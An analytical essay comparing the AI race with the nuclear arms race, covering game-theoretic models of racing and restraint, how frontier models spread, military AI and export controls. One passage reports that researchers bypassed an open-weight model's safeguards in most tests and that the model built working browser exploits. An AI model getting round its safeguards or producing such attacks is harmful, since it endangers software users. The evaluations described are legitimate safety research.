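Richardson's states react automatically. Game theory instead treats them as making choices, each knowing that the other is choosing too. Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to race or to hold back. In each cell, A's payoff comes first:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by restraining. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people who say that nobody can stop the AI race usually have something like it in mind.

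The table leaves out the possibility that racing ruins both states. Add a chance p that any racing, by one state or both, ends in a disaster that costs each of them 10 in place of the payoffs above. Racing alone then brings 4(1 − p) − 10p, which is 4 − 14p, and the other payoffs change in the same way:

| Outcome | No risk | Risk of p | Risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
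| One races: payoff to the racer | 4 | 4 − 14p | 2.6 |
| One races: payoff to the other | 0 | −10p | −1 |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 − 11p each | −0.1 each |

If B restrains, A now does better by restraining when 3 is more than 4 − 14p, which means p is above 1/14, or about 7%. Mutual restraint is then stable, because neither state gains by breaking it. But if B races, A still does better by racing, because 1 − 11p is more than −10p for any p below 1, so mutual racing is stable too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but will chase a hare if they doubt one another.

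In the original game, proof from inspectors that B had stopped would not persuade A to stop, because A could still get 4 by racing. A would need another reason, such as fear of later punishment. In the stag hunt, A will stop if it is sure enough that B has stopped, so trust and verification can be decisive. Restraint is the better bet if A's confidence that B will restrain itself is above (1 − p)/13p, where p is the risk. That threshold is about 69% at a risk of 10% and about 31% at a risk of 20%. If the risk is just above 1/14, A has to be almost certain.

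Each government acts on its own estimate of the risk, p. Suppose government A puts p at 20% and government B puts it at 2%. B will race whatever A does, and A's best reply is to race too, although A expects a bad result. So persuading only one government that the danger is real isn't enough to stop the race.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the American research institute RAND, reaches a similar result. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline speed and a faster one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them develops AGI. Cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived downsides outweigh the advantage of being first. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* finds the same switch to a stag hunt. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the switch comes when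 the risk of disaster reaches 10%.

Economists can also get a prisoner's dilemma by leaving the disaster out of what states care about. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each state wants to maximise its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so any pause for safety makes a state less secure if the rival keeps going. The justification for leaving out the disaster is that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) is a prospective one. That may describe how some governments think, but the model cannot test whether a large enough danger would restrain them, because it assumes that none would.

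*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the heads of two AI companies have described preferences like those in a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Both were speaking for companies rather than states, and offering a pause carries little risk when nobody expects it to happen.

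### How safety fares in a race

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, first published as an Oxford technical report in 2013. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, everyone suffers a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

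In a model by Armstrong and his co-authors, when two teams know each other's skill, the leader takes care equal to its lead divided by the enmity between them. If it took any more, the team behind would find it worthwhile to cut its own care and win. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's care is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, its care rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. Extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger. Surprisingly, knowing each other's skill can also increase it, because teams that know they are close will drop their precautions to win.

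*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between states whose knowledge grows over time. In each period, a state can wait and learn more or deploy the technology at once, in either a more powerful version or a safer one. An accident harms both states. The state that is behind usually waits if it is only moderately hostile to the leader or has little chance of winning. If it is more hostile and fairly close behind, it cuts corners on safety, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. The paper compares this state to a runner who is tempted to cheat because he is behind but could still win by taking a short cut.

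They also found that safety research can increase the danger. A safer technology is less likely to fail on any one use, but that may tempt states to deploy powerful versions they would otherwise have left alone. Beyond a certain point, further safety improvements reduce the total risk. Their example of a risk taken under pressure is the first atomic test. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it would not, but some worry remained until the test.

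Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are less optimistic about evenly matched rivals. In their model, two states each choose once between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, how far apart the states are and how much the winner gains. Both states may prefer to pause, both may race, each may be willing to pause if it trusts the other, or the leader may pause while the state behind tries to overtake it. Both are most likely to race when they are nearly level.

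Stafford and his co-authors would judge a close contest between the United States and China differently from Roussel and colleagues. Stafford's model has many moves and lets a state keep learning while it waits, which makes waiting more valuable to a state that is level with its rival. Roussel's model allows only one move. Stafford's seems closer to the real situation, since governments can change course every year. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* has seven authors, two of whom also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. Their affiliation doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a reason to check carefully the 15% figure, which the paper derives from surveys of AI researchers.

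*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models a race between two firms and examines how quickly each learns that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. The outcome also depends on trust, because each firm may suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, the firms may either stop at once or race to ruin. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can do harm when trust is moderate, because a firm may then prefer to keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped.

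*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) measures danger by how far the leading technology is ahead of safety research. In the model, firms always race when the risk is low. When it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, but the leader can slow down and let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can keep new capabilities secret for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

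In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, information makes things worse because teams choose only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only hurry. Transparency helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model because the firms keep watching each other, and one can stop in response to the other stopping. For states, knowing each other's strength probably matters less than being able to see a rival change course in time to respond.

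All of these results depend on players being rational, and real people may behave differently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The volunteers' appetite for risk could not alone explain their unsafe choices, which came partly from early momentum, the opponent's actions and fear of falling behind. But the risk fell on the person who took it, so the experiment is better evidence about competitive pressure than about how people treat a disaster that would strike both sides.

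### Is there a finish line?

In the American race against Germany, the first country to build the bomb could have used it to win the war. The race with the Soviet Union had no such finish line, and once each side could retaliate after an attack, further weapons made little difference. *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), by the former Pentagon officials Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, gives the department's estimates from the 1960s. If 400 one-megaton warheads reached Soviet targets, they would kill about 30% of the population and destroy 76% of industry. Doubling the number to 800 would raise those figures to only 39% and 77%.

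That made restraint less frightening. A cheat who hid fifty missiles would have gained very little, so a treaty could work without perfect inspection.

People who expect the AI race to have a winner think advanced AI will speed up AI research, so a small lead will grow into a lasting one. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that being months behind on AGI "could mean being permanently left behind". If he is right, a short secret sprint could be worth far more than fifty hidden missiles, and inspectors would have to catch it almost at once.

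The post also quotes Hunter Ash, who rejects the nuclear comparison because a state can build nuclear weapons without using them. Each superpower had its arsenal ready if the other attacked. According to Ash, people who fear AGI believe that building it and "firing" it are the same act, so a state that has agreed not to build it has nothing to retaliate with. This is a serious objection to a treaty that nobody can verify, but a weaker one to a pause that leaves both sides with their chips and engineers, because a state that caught the other cheating could start again. Whether it could do so in time depends on how fast the other state was progressing, and nobody knows how fast AI can improve itself.

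James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would change the basic nuclear balance. A state planning to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons could not test its plan in the real world, and the enemy could use decoys or disconnect its systems from outside networks. If so, the loser of an AI race could still deter an invasion, although the winner might dominate it in other ways. Karl Mueller adds that stability depends on what leaders believe. If they wrongly believe that the race has a finish line, states could still rush to reach it, just as belief in a missile gap that did not exist helped to start a real build-up.

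### Would states race even if the risk were high?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a great danger would not stop a race if the disaster would hit both sides equally. Holding back gives a state no protection from a rival's mistake, so the danger counts equally against racing and holding back and cancels out. Only the wish to avoid coming second is left to decide the state's choice.

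The game between A and B has the same feature. If the loss from a disaster is D instead of 10, and B is racing, A gets (1 − p) − Dp by racing and −Dp by restraining. The difference is 1 − p, however large D is. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which states deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it, and he finds that the region grows as the disaster gets worse. This is because states deploy under the same conditions as before, but expect to lose in more of them.

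An article from the Lowy Institute argues that nobody in a normal market would build a product with a 50% chance of exploding, but states may do so if the prize is the world and the explosion would kill the loser anyway. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. They see a precedent in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

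D cancels out only if the rival is already racing. If B restrains, A can avoid the disaster by restraining too, so D still affects A's choice. Mutual restraint is then stable when p is above 1/(4 + D), so with a D of 100 a risk of 1% is enough. Tan accepts this. In his view, the RAND game describes the time before a race starts, and his own describes a race already under way. His argument therefore depends on whether China is racing towards AGI, and the evidence that its government is doing so is thin. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. An American sprint could thus create the conditions in which Tan's argument holds.

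Tan's argument also holds only if the danger is about the same whether one state races or two. If a second racer makes both more careless, joining the race raises the risk. Suppose the risk is 10% when B races alone. A would do better to stay out if its entry raised the risk above about 18%. In Armstrong's and Stafford's models, pressure from a close rival makes developers take fewer precautions, so an increase is plausible, though no one can say how large it would be.

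Some historical evidence also counts against "Better dead than Red." Arthur Compton, who directed the Manhattan Project's work in Chicago, told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that when he heard Teller's fear about the atmosphere, he thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. He said he would have stopped the project if the chance had been above about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, later disputed the figure, and Compton was remembering events from seventeen years earlier. But if his account is right, fear of losing does not always override fear of a shared disaster. However, physicists could calculate the atmospheric risk and largely agree on the answer, an advantage governments lack with AI.

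The easiest assumption to doubt seems to be that the state in second place gets almost nothing. In the game with a 10% risk, the loser might be able to copy the winner's technology within months and so keep 1.5 instead of 0. If B races, A would then get 0.35 by restraining and −0.1 by racing, and restraint would be the better choice whatever B does. Tan shows that sharing enough of the prize would close the suicide region, and he proposes that the players agree to do so. If rivals can catch up quickly, the winner shares much of the prize even without an agreement.

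## Can a few states keep AI to themselves, as they tried to keep the bomb?

How quickly a rival catches up depends on which part of the work is hard. For nuclear weapons, the hard part was getting the plutonium or other fissile material, not designing the bomb. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California hired young physicists with no weapons experience and asked them to design a bomb from public sources. In under three years they had a plutonium design that the laboratory's experts thought would work.

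### Why the bomb spread slowly

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosion. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way chemically and weighs barely 1% more, so the two are very hard to separate. Weapons designers usually want uranium that is about 90% uranium-235. To produce it, the Manhattan Project pumped uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers in a building half a mile long at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Plutonium, the other bomb material, requires a reactor to make it from uranium-238 and a second plant to dissolve the dangerously radioactive fuel and extract it. Oak Ridge and the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, took more than four-fifths of the project's budget, while Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, took about 4%.

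Plants like these are hard to hide from aircraft and satellites. Centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it as a gas, need far less space and electricity. Iran put some of its centrifuges inside a mountain near Qom, but Western governments found the site and exposed it in 2009, before it was running. According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, a country with a civilian nuclear energy programme is more likely to have a parallel weapons programme detected, and it has more to lose from sanctions.

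Stolen designs saved time, but the country that got them still had to make the plutonium or enriched uranium. Two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, described the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence. The Soviet Union then had to find uranium, build a production reactor and extract the plutonium. The reactor started up in June 1948. The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya bought centrifuge parts but never got a plant working, and it gave up the equipment after 2003.

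Most countries that could have built a bomb decided not to. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* counts some 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired weapons they could deliver. Sweden and Switzerland explored building a bomb and stopped, while South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure. *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2020) credits this restraint to treaties, American promises to defend allies, and tough penalties for states caught seeking weapons.

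Few people at the time expected so much restraint. At *The President's News Conference* of 21 March 1963, Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. In fact there were six in 1970 and seven in 1975. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban, though, and gave those numbers for a world in which the talks failed. They partly succeeded that August, so his warning was not exactly a failed forecast. Other people made forecasts without that excuse. A survey by Senator Richard Lugar's office in 2004–05 suggested that as many as seven new nuclear states could appear by 2016, and The National Interest's *The End of Nuclear Proliferation?* found that none had. (That leaves out North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006 but had already said it was armed.)

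Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reviewed forecasts from the whole period and found that the bomb had consistently spread more slowly than most experts expected. Independent experts were more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies. Forecasts overestimated the spread partly because forecasters tended to pay more attention to who could build a bomb than to who wanted one, and partly because alarming forecasts led governments to act.

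*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* counts seven states that acquired nuclear weapons in the early Cold War and two in the late Cold War. Since then one more has acquired them, and South Africa has given up the six bombs it had built itself. That leaves the nine in SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026): the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Together they had an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet warheads in 1991 and had sent them all to Russia by the end of 1996.

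The first owners of the bomb therefore failed to keep it to themselves, but eight more owners in eight decades is a slow leak.

### What a frontier model is made from

A frontier model also needs scarce inputs, and chips are the closest match to fissile material. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, including Nvidia's, and three companies make the fast memory that goes with them. ASML in the Netherlands sells the only machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and each machine costs well over $100 million. These suppliers are chokepoints, and few materials in the nuclear industry have ever depended on one seller.

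AI chips differ from plutonium in two important ways. Companies make them by the million for ordinary customers, so nobody can track them the way inspectors track plutonium, by the kilogram. And physics fixes the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, while the compute needed for a given level of AI keeps falling as methods improve. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Restricting chips can therefore protect a lead at the frontier much better than it can keep others from gaining any particular capability.

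Electricity limits AI development in some places, but states can hardly withhold it from their rivals, since every large country generates it and China generates more than twice as much as the United States. Researchers move between countries. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts junior researchers' pay at OpenAI and Anthropic at around twice DeepSeek's, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay. That helps the United States, but those who leave take what they know with them.

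Algorithms spread even faster. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several rivals built their own reasoning models within months. One was DeepSeek's R1, which Epoch AI estimates took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. Epoch guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

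Epoch AI doubts that cleverness can make up for a shortage of chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two leading Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Richer companies can also copy poorer ones' ideas and afford more experiments. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap with the United States may be widening. Epoch AI forecast in April 2026 that it probably wouldn't narrow much for two or three years. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, so it seems reasonable to bet that the United States will lead. It's harder to predict how far behind the others will be, because a finished model can spread in ways that a bomb can't.

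### Downloading, imitating and stealing a model

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model, whatever it cost to train. The weights of DeepSeek's R1 take up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

The simplest way for AI to spread is for a company to release an open-weight model deliberately. The nearest nuclear precedent is probably the Soviet promise in 1957 to give China a sample atomic bomb. Moscow changed its mind in 1959, before handing it over, and withdrew its advisers the next year, so China had to finish the work alone. A company can't take back a model it has released, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that users can strip out the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them.

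The clearest case so far is hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. The company gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. In August the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass its safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, and have an interest in making open release look reckless. But independent researchers also found the model dangerous. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks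 on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked from fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet sent to users, which is easier than finding an unknown weakness.

If that is proliferation, it's proliferation to everyone at once. It also helps defenders, who can run the same model on their own software, whereas nobody can use a bomb to make other people's bombs less effective. This difference is one reason to be careful with the word "proliferation".

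A second leak is distillation, in which a company puts a huge number of questions to a rival's model and trains its own on the answers. Google has complained that one actor prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times for this purpose, according to Fast Company Middle East. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Every answer an AI company sells is something a competitor could use to train its own model, while buying electricity from a foreign reactor doesn't teach a country how to build one.

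DeepSeek showed both the strengths and the limits of distillation by training smaller models on R1's answers. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold disadvantage in compute severalfold but doesn't eliminate it. Distilled models may also do better on tests than in real use. Outsiders can only distill a model they can query, so a company could protect its best model by not selling access to it.

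Theft is the third. Fuchs could pass on a description of a bomb, but a spy who copies a model's weights has the finished product, and the owner may not notice because the original is still there. The best-known cases so far have been leaks by people with legitimate access. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly online. In January 2024 an early version of a model by the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral blamed a customer's employee. A thief would still need many chips to run a frontier model for an army or a large intelligence service, but a modest number might be enough for a few hundred specialists attacking a rival's networks.

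### How long does a lead last?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days between its release and the first time a closed model scored as high on a broad index of tests. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 4 November 2026, was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, only because no better open-weight model had come out in the meantime. By comparison, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 1,505 days after the United States did.

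Others have measured the gap differently. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index, which it has used to compare open-weight models with closed ones and Chinese models with American ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch's index built from cybersecurity tests. AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and in simulated company networks.

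| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, with closed models | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight with closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, by length of task | about 4.4 months |
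| Epoch AI | Chinese with American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models, hacking only | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models, hacking only | 4–7 months |

The true gaps may be somewhat longer, partly because these comparisons leave out models that AI laboratories haven't released. Raschka's method can also understate the lag when the leader moves in jumps. He puts Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, 71 days behind, counting from the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But he counts from that date once an open model has passed GPT-4o's predecessors, even if it hasn't caught up with GPT-4o itself. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, averaged several tests and concluded that open models had matched GPT-4o only in December, with DeepSeek V3, seven months after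 GPT-4o's release.

Test scores may not predict performance on real work either. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best closed models did well at the clearly defined tasks, while open-weight models struggled even with those. They also warn that some of the hacking scores are based on only a few tests.

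scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out a further problem. All these figures count back to when the leader was where the follower is now. The more useful question is how long the follower will take to reach where the leader is today, and that is a forecast. If the leader is speeding up, the answer will be longer than the gap that anyone can measure. For hacking, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's index in October, close to the 162 and 165 of two closed models from April, but by then the best closed models had reached 171.

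It isn't clear that the gap is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in 2026. On Raschka's broader index, the lag at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek's R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and then 175 for Amazon's model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) treats Kimi K3 as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and ten weeks later Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on important tests. But most of those tests didn't measure cyber capabilities, and the later figures for hacking are close to the lower end of Amodei's range.

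Still, even if the real gap were four times what Raschka found for Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would be about eight and a half months, much less time than any country took to follow the United States to the bomb. Judged by how quickly others catch up, hoarding frontier models works much worse than hoarding nuclear weapons did.

States are having more success hoarding the ability to make AI models than hoarding the models themselves. By Epoch AI's measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and the ones close behind are mostly Chinese. Nine countries can make a nuclear weapon, and probably fewer can train a model comparable to the best. The rest can download one, but they depend on someone continuing to release such models for free.

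### Companies with something to sell

Companies will largely decide whether they continue. Companies also helped build the bomb. DuPont built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, but it worked to the government's orders and owned none of the plutonium. In 1946 Congress made the government the sole owner of fissile material and restricted nuclear information so tightly that even Britain, a partner in the Manhattan Project, lost access to it.

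An AI company that kept its best model secret on the same terms would soon run out of money. It has to sell access, and any customer might imitate the model. A company that is behind may gain from giving its model away, since that wins users and hurts rivals who charge. Epoch AI describes how companies reconsider this choice. Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has been moving towards them. Meta's chief executive praised open models in a 2024 essay, but the company later drew back from them. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and declined to impose one. None of this looks like states hoarding a weapon, but companies could stop releasing free models for purely commercial reasons.

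Companies can also keep their models to themselves, as Anthropic did for a while with Mythos Preview. If a model were most valuable for its owner's own research, the owner would have less reason to sell it, and both imitation and open release would slow down. Governments could then ask for access or take it. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* notes that Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with state security bodies on request. In the United States, companies and the government influence each other. For example, the army has made senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir officers in a new unit called Detachment 201.

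Private ownership of AI has mostly helped smaller countries. They can't afford to train their own models, but Google, Meta and OpenAI have dropped their early bans on military use, and the Belfer Center expects this to let smaller states license models for their armed forces.

### AI on the battlefield

Military AI has spread differently, because much of it doesn't need a frontier model. A drone can track a tank on camera using a small model on a cheap computer.

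Middle powers were early users of military AI. In Libya in 2020, forces allied with the government used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating troops. A United Nations panel reported the following year that the drones were designed to attack without a data link to an operator. Whether any of them did so is disputed. Israel's military has used AI to choose targets since at least its war in Gaza in May 2021. Aviv Kochavi, its commander at the time, later said that a system had produced 100 targets a day, whereas analysts used to find about 50 a year.

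In the war that began in October 2023, Israel used two AI systems, Gospel and Lavender, which the Belfer Center describes as tools for high-precision targeting. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The military denied that it kept a list of people to kill. The military also relied heavily on American companies. The Associated Press reported that by March 2024 the military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI was nearly 200 times what it had been just before the Hamas attack.

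Ukraine made close to two million drones in 2024, but Kateryna Bondar of CSIS found that its forces bought only about 10,000 with AI guidance that year. The guidance keeps a drone on target in the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the link to the pilot. Bondar reported that it raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. In February 2025 the German company Helsing announced 6,000 AI-equipped drones for Ukraine, on top of an earlier 4,000. On 1 June that year Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones that it had smuggled into the country in lorries, and destroyed several bombers built to carry nuclear weapons. Ukrainian officials said that AI took over for some of the drones when the signal failed.

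Russia spread the same technology on its side. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence took apart a Russian drone called the V2U and found that it searched for targets using a small Nvidia computer of a type sold for robots. Such computers are far easier to obtain than enriched uranium.

The evidence on armed groups is harder to interpret. Kempkey and colleagues count five drone attacks by Mexican cartels in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first six months of 2023. People linked to cartels have also reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly attack drones. In July 2024 the Houthi movement in Yemen, which Iran supplies, hit Tel Aviv with a drone from about 2,000 kilometres away. But most of these weapons had a human pilot or flew a route set in advance, and Kempkey and colleagues say that the cartels have so far gained human skill and not AI. So the figures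 show that drones have spread to armed groups, but they are only indirect evidence about AI. The step from drones to AI is fairly small, since it takes a cheap computer and software that many people can write, whereas no armed group has ever come close to getting a nuclear weapon.

Those who think a few states can keep AI to themselves could reply that all this concerns only the cheaper systems. Rifles spread everywhere while a few countries kept the aircraft carriers. Simple drones could likewise spread while a few countries keep the best AI for intelligence, planning and hacking.

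A few states do seem able to keep control of AI used for intelligence. During the liberation of Kherson in 2022, Ukraine used software from the American company Palantir to combine commercial satellite images with secret reports and find Russian positions. This depended on satellites, informants, data links and trained analysts, which no one can download. Ukraine could use the system because Americans were willing to supply it. The owner of such a system can share it with many friendly armies without permanently giving anything up.

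Planning is somewhere in between. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used DeepSeek's open model to generate military simulations, according to the Belfer Center, and any country could do the same. But such simulations need good data about real forces to help a commander win, which again favours states that already have large armed forces and spend a lot on watching others.

The reply is weakest for hacking. By the autumn of 2026 an open-weight model could produce a working browser attack for $1,000, whereas a year earlier people might have grouped hacking with intelligence work as something only a few states could do well. But in AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 had and then stalled. That network had no defenders, and a full operation against an alert government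 still takes people, patience and some knowledge of the target. Still, AISI estimates that each attempt at the simulated attack costs about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker can afford to fail very often.

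## Do export restrictions on AI work as nuclear ones did?

A government that can't stop people from copying a finished AI model can still withhold the chips needed to train and run it. The United States and its allies spent decades trying to withhold the ingredients of the bomb, starting with uranium ore. In June 1944 the American and British governments set up the Combined Development Trust to buy up uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo. By the end of 1945 the Trust estimated that the two governments and their partners controlled about 97% of the world's output. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. But Soviet troops had occupied old silver mines in Saxony that also held uranium, and Soviet geologists found more ore in Central Asia. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

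### The nuclear controls and what they achieved

The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, covered knowledge as well as materials. Nearly everything about making nuclear weapons became "restricted data", secret from the moment anyone thought of it, and people who passed it on in order to harm the United States could face the death penalty. The Act made no exception for Britain, although British physicists had worked at Los Alamos and Roosevelt had promised Churchill in 1944 that the two countries would go on collaborating after the war. Officials had misfiled the American copy of that promise, and the congressmen who drafted the Act didn't know about it. But they knew that police in London had arrested the British physicist Alan Nunn May in March for passing atomic secrets to Soviet agents in Canada.

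British ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb of their own, and Britain tested it less than six years later. Congress relaxed the law for Britain in 1958, after the British had also tested a hydrogen bomb. The Act had delayed an ally's bomb and made it more expensive, while the Soviet Union already had the plutonium bomb design from its spies.

In January 1950 the United States and its allies began to coordinate an embargo on the Soviet bloc through a committee in Paris known as CoCom. It had no treaty, and every member had a veto. Its lists covered weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, such as machine tools and computers. CoCom did not stop the Soviet nuclear build-up. It may have done more to hold back Soviet computing, which Western analysts in the 1980s usually put five to ten years behind the West. It is hard to say how much of that lag the embargo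 caused, because the Soviet economy also struggled to make goods that were not embargoed.

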